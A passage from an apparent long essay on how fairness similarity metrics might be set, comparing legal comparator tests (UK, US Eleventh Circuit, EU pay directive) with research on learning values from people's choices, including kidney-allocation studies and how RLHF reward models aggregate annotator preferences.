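Courts have spent decades deciding who is comparable, and they have to give reasons that a higher court can reject. Discrimination cases often depend on this decision, because a dismissed worker may have to show that the employer treated, or would have treated, a "comparator" better, meaning someone in a similar position but of another race or sex. Legislatures name some of the differences that count, rather than defining a distance between two workers, and leave workers, employers and judges to argue about the rest.

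### Material differences in British law

Section 23 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the people compared. It doesn't define "material", so a tribunal must decide which differences matter for the decision in dispute.

Parliament has settled a few questions about who is comparable. In claims of direct disability discrimination, a person's circumstances include their abilities, so the right comparator for a disabled typist who works slowly is a non-disabled typist who works equally slowly. In cases about sexual orientation, it makes no difference that one person is married and the other is in a civil partnership, so that feature in effect has a weight of zero in the comparison.

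Other differences are harder to classify. Employment Cases Update's *Smith v Department for Business & Skills* describes a severance scheme that capped payments at six months' pay for staff aged 60 or over. Colleagues younger than 58 years and 9 months could receive up to 21 months' pay, but with a reduced pension because they would draw it for longer. One hearing dealt only with whether the older and younger staff were in materially different circumstances. Both groups lost their jobs under the same scheme, but their pensions differed in value because of their ages. Counting that difference as material could make treating people differently by age look like treating different cases differently.

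A tribunal can also use an imaginary comparator. Thompsons' *Hypothetical comparator* describes the case of Mr Whittaker, a teacher whose school had disciplined him over his contact with a child. An employment tribunal reasoned that the school would more readily have believed a heterosexual teacher who said he was giving pastoral support. The school appealed, arguing that the tribunal had not identified a comparator in the same circumstances. The appeal tribunal noticed that the lower tribunal had misread a report that his conduct "could be considered" early grooming as a finding that it was. The lower tribunal had also assumed, without explanation, that the word "grooming" had influenced the disciplinary panel. The appeal judges could find these errors because the tribunal had written down its reasoning, whereas the undergraduates who compared defendants for Jung and colleagues left no reasons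 that anyone could check.

### How the breadth of the test decided one case

In employment discrimination cases, American courts ask whether two workers were "similarly situated". Under the framework from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case, a worker without direct evidence of discrimination can start by showing that the employer treated a similarly situated person outside her group better. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision. If it does, she must show that the reason was a pretext.

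In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia, considered how similar the two people must be. Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective, had a heart attack in 2009. The next year, her police chief required all officers to carry Tasers and to take a five-second shock in training. Her doctor recommended against using a Taser or pepper spray on or near her, and the chief put her on unpaid leave. The city dismissed her after she used up her paid leave without completing the paperwork for medical leave.

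Lewis named two white male officers as comparators. Cliff McClure failed a balance test in 2014, got 90 days of unpaid leave to improve, and passed on a second attempt. Walker Heard failed an agility test in 2013 and spent 449 days on unpaid leave before the city dismissed him. Lewis had been on leave for 21 days.

The court admitted that its earlier decisions were "a mess". Some required comparators to be "nearly identical", some accepted "same or similar" conduct, and some applied both standards at once. The city wanted to keep the "nearly identical" standard. Lewis proposed a standard from another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, under which a comparator is close enough unless the differences make the comparison "effectively useless".

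The majority rejected all three and required the worker and her comparator to be "similarly situated in all material respects". It thought "nearly identical" might lead judges to dismiss valid claims, since no two workers are exactly alike. It found Lewis's proposal too loose, because two people can be alike in some random way that gives no reason to suspect discrimination. It also expected her test to involve courts in ordinary staffing decisions and send almost every claim to a full trial. A valid comparator need not have the same job title as the worker, but will normally have behaved in the same basic way under the same policy, usually under the same supervisor, and have a similar work record.

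| Who decided | Standard | Were the two men comparable to Lewis? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court | "Nearly identical" and "same or similar" | No, under either |
| Appeal panel, 2017 | Rejected "nearly identical" for this kind of case | Yes |
| Majority of the full court, 2019 | All material respects | No |
| Three dissenting judges, 2019 | All material respects | Yes |

In the last two rows, judges apply the same words to the same three officers. Lewis described all three as officers whom the city had put on leave because they could not meet a physical requirement of the job. The majority found this description too broad. The city had acted in different years and under different policies, and the two men could improve their balance or agility with training, while Lewis's heart condition was chronic. The dissenters answered that these differences were too minor to matter, because the city had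 considered all three unfit to patrol.

In individual fairness terms, choosing between "nearly identical" and "not useless" means choosing how small the distance between two people must be for them to count as alike. The majority and the dissenters agreed on this cutoff, at least in words, but disagreed about which features the distance metric d should include. A regulator who set only the cutoff would have left that decisive question open.

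The majority also counted a change in the employer's own rules as a material difference. About two years after it dismissed Lewis, Union City adopted the fitness policy that gave the men 90 days. It makes sense to treat people under different policies as different when the policies reflect real differences in their work. But doing so gives an employer some control over who can be compared with whom, which is the kind of influence Dwork and colleagues wanted to keep from the vendor.

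The judges also disagreed about when to make a detailed comparison. The dissenters wanted a rough one at the first step and a detailed one only after the employer had given its reason. They argued that a strict test at the start makes the court consider the employer's reasons before the worker has had a chance to show that those reasons are a pretext. The majority replied that without a proper comparison, any qualified minority employee who lost a job could raise a presumption of discrimination, even one fired for lateness.

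The new standard affected cases already under way. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) said in a March opinion that it had sent a worker named Johnson's claim back to the trial court because *Lewis* was decided while his case was pending. His case was back before the appeals court seven years after *Lewis*.

### Equal pay for different jobs

Under equal pay law, jobs can be compared even if they have little in common. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive to strengthen the application of the principle of equal pay* (EU Directive 2023/970, 2023) covers men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. It names four criteria for judging value: skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. EU guidelines had already identified these as enough to evaluate the tasks in any organisation. Employers may add other relevant criteria if they can justify them, and may pay people in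 equally valuable jobs differently for objective reasons such as performance.

The directive allows a wider range of comparators than the *Lewis* majority did. The two workers need not have held their jobs at the same time, and they need not share an employer if a single source, such as a collective agreement covering several firms, sets their pay. Where no real comparator exists, a worker can use statistics or argue how the employer would have treated an imaginary one. The European Parliament and Council wanted to help workers in sectors such as care, where a woman may have no male colleague to compare herself with.

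### A points scheme

Employers often apply these criteria by assigning points. Suppose an employer scores two jobs from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with higher scores for harsher working conditions.

| | Skills | Effort | Responsibility | Working conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job P | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Job Q | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The employer gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and totals the weighted scores, so the result depends on the weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, P is worth 3.2 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 6.0 and Q is worth 2.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 5.4.

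| Weights, in the same order | P | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | P is worth more |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | Equal value |
| 0.25 each | 5.0 | 5.5 | Q is worth more |

Moving a tenth of the weight from skills to working conditions gives the two jobs the same score, and equal weights give Q a higher score than P. If mostly men do P and mostly women do Q, the choice of weights could decide whether the women have a claim.

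The scheme defines the distance between two jobs as the difference between their totals. With w for the weights, and p and q for the two jobs' scores,

d(P, Q) = |w₁(p₁ − q₁) + w₂(p₂ − q₂) + w₃(p₃ − q₃) + w₄(p₄ − q₄)|.

This is a very restricted Mahalanobis distance, in which each entry in the table K is the product of two weights. Because differences can cancel out, very different jobs can be at distance zero. P and Q differ by at least two points on every criterion and their straight-line distance is 5.3, but their distance under the second set of weights is 0. This is intended in law, since the purpose of equal value is to allow comparisons between unlike jobs. A credit score can also place very different borrowers at distance zero, though it is less obvious that anyone intended this.

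Fleisher's objection about values with no common scale applies here too, so someone has to stipulate the weights. But the weights are stated openly, so a worker in job Q can see that working conditions count for a tenth and argue that they should count for a fifth.

The directive leaves the weighting to the employer, who is supposed to weigh each criterion by its relevance to the specific job. Taken literally, this would allow different weights for different jobs. If two jobs both scored 8, 4, 6 and 2, one would be worth 6.0 under the first set of weights and the other 5.0 under equal weights. The directive also requires pay structures that allow employers to compare the value of different jobs, which is hard to do without common weights.

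Equal value also differs from the inequality in individual fairness, which allows at most a small difference in treatment for a small distance. If P is worth 6.0 and Q 5.4, the rule on equal value sets no limit on how much more P may pay. Employers usually group jobs into grades, which creates a similar problem at the boundaries. If one grade runs from 5.0 to 5.9, a job worth 5.9 is grouped with a job worth 5.0 and not with P, although it is only 0.1 below P.

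### Workers' representatives and the pay audit

Article 4 of the directive has employers agree the criteria with workers' representatives, where there are any. As Ius Laboris' *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) explains, larger employers must also regularly report their gender pay gaps. If men's and women's pay differs by 5 per cent or more within a category of workers, and the employer can neither justify the gap nor eliminate it within six months, it must carry out a joint pay assessment, which employee representatives oversee.

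This procedure combines a judgment of similarity with a group test, as Fleisher recommended for algorithms, but the result of the group test depends on how jobs are categorised. Suppose only men do job P, earning 22 euros an hour, and only women do job Q, earning 20. If the employer's weights put P and Q in separate categories, neither category contains both sexes, so there is no gap to report. If the weights make the jobs equal in value, they belong in one category, where the women earn 9 per cent less than the men. Representatives who see only the pay figures would miss the effect of the weights, so their say over the criteria may matter more than their role in the audit.

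Swedish unions and workers' representatives played a pivotal role in introducing job evaluation in the 1980s, according to Lewis Silkin's *Pay transparency directive* (2024). But their bargaining power doesn't guarantee a neutral scheme, because a union whose members mostly do P has reason to favour weights that rank P first.

### Where national laws stand

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. In September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported that 22 of the 27 had not fully done so and that the European Commission had opened no formal proceedings against them. By 20 November, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026), six countries had laws in force: Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia and Spain. Finland's parliament had approved its package, but the president had not yet ratified it.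 Five more countries had partial rules, such as Austria's and Belgium's for public employees. Sweden's government had completed a draft but did not intend to introduce it, and wanted the EU to reopen the directive.

The directive sets only minimum requirements, as the European Parliament (2023) describes them, and countries differ in how they define equal value.

| Country | Status in November 2026 | How it defines equal value |
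|---|---|---|
| Italy | In force | By the job levels in national collective agreements, which the law presumes to comply |
| Lithuania | In force | By five criteria, adding qualifications to the directive's four |
| Malta | In force | By the directive's four criteria |
| Netherlands | Bill before parliament | By criteria that need the works council's consent |
| Poland | Recruitment rules only | By three criteria, leaving out working conditions |

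Such differences can reverse the ranking of the same two jobs from one jurisdiction to another. With equal weights on all four criteria, Q is worth more than P (5.5 to 5.0). If working conditions are dropped and the other three criteria are weighted equally, P is worth more than Q (6.0 to 5.3).

Employers' first reports are due in June 2027 in five of the six countries with laws in force, and in 2028 in Lithuania. Until then, nobody can use the reports to check how often employers' weights separate jobs done mostly by men from jobs done mostly by women.

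### Deciding one comparison at a time

Legal institutions can decide who is similar to whom without a metric. They usually start from a complaint, as do the algorithms in which a judge objects to an unfairly treated pair. Both sides can then dispute which differences matter, and the losing side can appeal. Legislatures can also rule that a difference must not count. This process comes closer to meeting Dwork's demand that people be able to argue about the metric than any of the experiments with defendants.

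But the procedure is slow and covers few pairs. Lewis's case involved two comparisons, and nine years after her dismissal the judges still disagreed about both. Even a small lender has far too many pairs of applicants to settle this way. People also complain only about differences they know of. A 2020 evaluation of the EU's earlier equal pay rules found that workers lacked the pay information they needed to bring a successful claim. The pairs that reach court are therefore a poor sample from which to learn a metric for everyone else.

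A court decides whether two people are comparable, but seldom how far apart they are, so a judgment rarely gives a lender the distances it needs. A points scheme supplies numbers in advance, but it measures jobs instead of people, usually within one organisation, and a court may reject its weights. Dwork and colleagues imagined a regulator imposing a metric, but neither judgments nor points schemes provide a complete one. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, wrote that comparators will "ordinarily" have had the same supervisor, and left later judges to recognise the exceptions. A programmer applying that rule to every pair of applicants would have to replace "ordinarily" with a weight, which the judgment does not determine.

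## Evidence from learning other values from people

Besides similarity, researchers try to learn many other values from people's answers. Some ask members of the public which patient should receive a kidney, and AI developers ask people which of two replies a chatbot should give. These projects rely on many of the same assumptions as a learned similarity metric, and researchers have tested some of them more thoroughly in this work than in work on similarity, including the assumption that people give the same answer when they see a question again.

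### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details varied to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three hard. The researchers ran two versions of the study and analysed the answers of participants who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in one version and 52 in the other.

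Stability is the share of times a person made their more frequent choice, so it cannot be lower than 50 per cent. In the second study, stability was at least 99 per cent for each easy pair. The table shows the hard pairs, in which the patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant.

| Years of life gained (A, B) | Elderly dependents (A, B) | Years waiting (A, B) | Answers favouring A | Average stability |
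|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20 | 2, 1 | 5, 7 | 63% | 86% |
| 10, 20 | 1, 0 | 5, 3 | 53% | 86% |
| 5, 10 | 0, 2 | 7, 3 | 72% | 88% |

People therefore departed from their usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of their answers to the hard pairs. Two answers from the same person to the same pair would conflict more often, roughly a fifth of the time, because either could be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

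Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the second pair in the table, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they made it. Their choices were also less stable when the weights Boerstler and colleagues estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they were wavering over close calls. Close calls reveal the most about the point at which a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

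Answers to the second pair split 53 to 47, which could mean either that people were indifferent or that they firmly disagreed with each other. Repeating the questions helps distinguish between the two, which a single survey cannot do. Average stability was 86 per cent, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if everyone had answered at random, so most people did have a view, and their views conflicted.

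None of the experiments with criminal defendants reports such repeat answers, but the kidney figures can be used to estimate how much inconsistency could matter there. If Shah's respondents departed from their own usual answers 14 per cent of the time, two respondents with identical views would agree on about 76 per cent of the gaps between risk scores. The actual figure was a little over 70 per cent, so inconsistency could explain much of the apparent disagreement about tolerance. But people in the kidney study were this inconsistent only on the hard pairs, so it may explain much less.

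Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, predictions matched 80 per cent of the time between different sessions of the same person and 73 per cent of the time between different people. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves so little more than with others. The gap may be small partly because each session's model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of their sessions and so contained less error. Even when an artificial participant followed one fixed rule throughout, predictions from its separate sessions matched only 89 per cent of the time.

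Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions in a larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*. On average, they changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The models fitted to their answers also became less alike over time, though only slightly for the group as a whole. The error rate of individual models was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects.

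Some participants relied on fewer details of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right. A regulator who asked a panel about similarity twice, a year apart, would have the same difficulty deciding which answers to use.

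### Reasons that don't fit fixed weights

Even a perfectly stable judge may not reason the way a formula assumes. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. The participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices.

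Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight on each feature cannot express. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Another put years of life first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Two thought that dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Four people, while explaining their reasons, changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant.

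A model with fixed weights gives every additional dependent the same value. If someone cares only whether a person has any dependents, the first should be worth, say, 1 point and the second nothing, so a weight of 0.5 would be wrong for both. A Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation because it uses only the differences between two people's features. A judge might think that a defendant with no past offences is very different from one with a single offence, but see little difference between nine offences and ten. The formula gives both pairs the same distance if the defendants are otherwise alike. Recoding the number of offences as "none" or "some" would solve the problem for this judge, but a researcher would first have to know that the judge thinks this way.

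Asking people how much weight they give each feature doesn't help much. When Keswani and colleagues described five decision strategies to the participants, many said that assigning weights to features was closest to what they did. But they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more.

A model can predict choices well even when its formula is wrong. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that passes each feature through a learned rule and then adds up the results. The rule can be a threshold or depend on another feature. They compared this model with one that uses fixed weights, both on Boerstler and colleagues' data and on answers from five simulated people who followed rules like those described in the interviews.

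| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The figures show how often each model correctly predicted choices it was not trained on. Learned rules were clearly better for the simulated people but hardly better for the real ones. Most pairs in the kidney studies combined features at random, and in many of these a threshold and a weight would favour the same patient.

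Fixed weights may therefore predict a person's choices adequately, but they can misstate the person's reasons. According to the model with learned rules, one participant in the first study cared about extra years of life only when a patient had no dependents, and the fixed weights did not show this. People who read the published weights of a similarity metric could argue about a rule that none of the judges had used.

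### From comparisons to a reward

AI developers use comparisons to train chatbots, in a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called annotators see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every reply a a score r(a), so that the probability of an annotator preferring reply a to reply b is

exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

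This is the Bradley-Terry model that Olson and colleagues applied to triplet queries. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The standard method pools everyone's answers and treats disagreement as random error.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this pooling does when the answers depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. In their example, a company trains an assistant that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20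 per cent gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But four out of five comparisons favour answers without it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. They also proved that pooled reward learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics behind this result to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's own work.

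### How Borda count can overrule a majority

Suppose three annotators rank replies A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to both B and C. But under Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, B wins with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 and C gets 2.

Fitting a reward model to the same answers gives scores of 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The table compares the annotators' choices with the fitted model's predictions.

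| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every comparison wrong and reverses the majority's preference between A and B. A single score for each reply cannot match all three percentages, so the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the model correctly predicts each reply's average win rate, or Borda count (60 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C).

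All five annotators think C is worse than B, yet including C makes B beat A. Without C, A would have won by three votes to two. The three annotators who favour A could also make it win by falsely ranking B last, which would give A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. Other methods would choose A even if everyone answered honestly. Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority answer before fitting the reward model, which, according to Halpern and colleagues, ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to win comparisons against rival chatbots rather than to achieve a high score. By choosing a method, developers therefore also choose whose preferences prevail.

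The result also applies to similarity, because Olson and colleagues' model of triplet answers has the same form as the reward model, with closeness to a given person in place of reward. Suppose five judges rank three loan applicants, A, B and C, by how similar they are to Rosa. Three judges rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If each distance could be set freely, pooling the judges' answers would place B closest to Rosa, although three of the five judges consider A closer than B. With a Mahalanobis distance, the pooled ranking would also depend on the applicants' features, because the same weights determine every distance.

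Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features can also make pooled learning rank one reply above another that every annotator prefers, according to a proof by Ge and others that Halpern and colleagues describe. Similarly, a panel that counts objections can impose limits on a bank even if no panel member wanted them.

Reward learning also requires a similarity metric. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding these to the comparisons can change the scores of other replies. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, but someone has to choose how to measure that resemblance.

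### Keeping people's views apart

Developers often discard samples that annotators disagree on before training the reward model. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which collected preferences about text, images and other media, reports discarding 15 per cent of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree which output was better. This makes the remaining data more consistent, but it removes the cases in which it matters whose judgment the system follows.

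Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed recording disagreement by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the harmful reply in 25 per cent of tests with requests designed to trick a chatbot. A model that predicted a range and judged each reply by a score near the bottom of it did so in 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the idea further with four datasets in which several people judged each comparison.

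A range shows that people disagree but not who holds which view. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that learns a few basic reward functions and gives each annotator a personal mix of them. The developer can then choose a jury from these models of the annotators. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. They find that methods of this general kind tend to work best when they let annotators differ but also draw on what they have in common. Estimates for people who answered only a few questions then rely more on everyone else's answers.

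According to studies that Xu and Jurgens review, knowing an annotator's demographic group may add little to models of that person's judgments, although it matters more for subjects such as hate speech. Xu and Jurgens also observe that researchers usually describe how fairly these models treat different annotators without arguing for a definition of fair treatment.

Separate models also need more answers from each person. Developers can use AI to predict these answers, but Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, point out that the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Because only a limited number of questions can be put to people, their method chooses the ones whose answers would most improve a measure of overall welfare. The designer decides how that measure weighs one person's gain against another's, and can give some people priority.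 Many datasets do not record who gave each answer, and *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) looks for ways to learn from such data while still adapting to individual users.

All of these methods assume that people have views to keep separate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check this first. In PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For requests that differed only in wording, 17 per cent of the pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart.

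Removing the least consistent annotators from the second dataset changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random error, because inconsistent annotators also tend to judge more permissively. However, someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points, so the consistency measure may partly reflect strictness. A developer who removed inconsistent annotators could end up with a stricter panel without meaning to. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting reward model.

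Asking each person more than one question can help separate indifference from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison from each annotator, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between two strong opinions, because each answer is chosen half the time in both cases. Two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them under certain assumptions about how people choose. For example, if everyone answered the same question twice, people with strong opinions would nearly always repeat their answer, while indifferent people would repeat it half the time.

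### Where a reward differs from a similarity metric

A reward specifies which outcomes a system should aim for, while a similarity metric only limits how differently a decision-maker may treat two people, regardless of how well it treats them. Learning one is therefore not always a good guide to learning the other.

Training can magnify a small error in a reward. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training at strength s multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(s × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a chatbot was originally equally likely to give replies A and B, the difference of 0.31 in their scores makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A when s is 1, and about 21 times as likely when s is 10. An error in a similarity metric has a more limited effect on any one pair. If the metric overstates the distance between Ben and Carla by 0.1,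 the bank can widen the gap in their chances by at most 0.1 more than it should. But the bank may well use all of that extra 0.1 if doing so is profitable.

Judges who disagree about how different two people are can also be cautious and use the smallest distance any of them gives, so that none of them objects that the two are treated too differently. Annotators who disagree about which of two replies is better cannot do this, because the chatbot has to favour one reply or treat them as equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues did something partly equivalent by judging each reply by the bottom of its range of scores, but people who strongly prefer a controversial reply will still be dissatisfied.

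Scale also matters for a similarity metric in a way that it does not for a reward. Random errors by annotators shrink both learned scores and learned distances. Halving every score does not change which reply is best, and the developer can compensate by training at twice the strength. But halving every distance would forbid some policies that the judges consider fair.

Counting objections avoids some of the problems with Borda count. Under Bechavod and Roth's rule, a judge who already objects to a gap between two applicants gains nothing by exaggerating the objection, since each one counts once. The rule also doesn't require a single score that fits everybody's answers. Unstable answers and unsuitable formulas are more likely to affect both rewards and similarity metrics, since both depend on people answering consistently and on a model that can represent their answers.

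### When pooled answers are good enough

Many developers would reply that pooling works. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has succeeded on tasks where annotators largely agree, and Ghafouri and colleagues think its assumptions plausibly hold when one reply is clearly better than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled reward learning ranks options by their average benefit under certain conditions. The main condition is that the variation between people in how much they value an option has the same distribution for every option and is independent across options. The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because income strongly affects the value of one kind of information and has little effect on the value of the rest.

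In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when they learned from comparisons that people and AI systems had checked against clear guidelines. But in early experiments, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led the models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Pooling therefore worked in this case partly because conflicting preferences were kept out of the data.

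Borda count can also suit a developer who wants replies that few people strongly dislike. In the example with five annotators, everyone ranks B first or second, while two rank A last, so this developer could reasonably prefer B even though a majority would choose A. Critics answer that this favours bland replies over distinctive ones, but blandness may be acceptable in a product that millions of people use.

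The kidney studies support pooling for easy questions. On the easy pairs, people hardly ever changed their answers and agreed with each other more than 99 per cent of the time, so a single survey would have been enough. Boerstler and colleagues accept that stability of 80 to 90 per cent is adequate for many purposes, such as choices between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, where it matters little if someone would choose differently tomorrow. For decisions as serious as who receives a kidney, they recommend asking the same people the same hard questions more than once before basing a policy on the answers.
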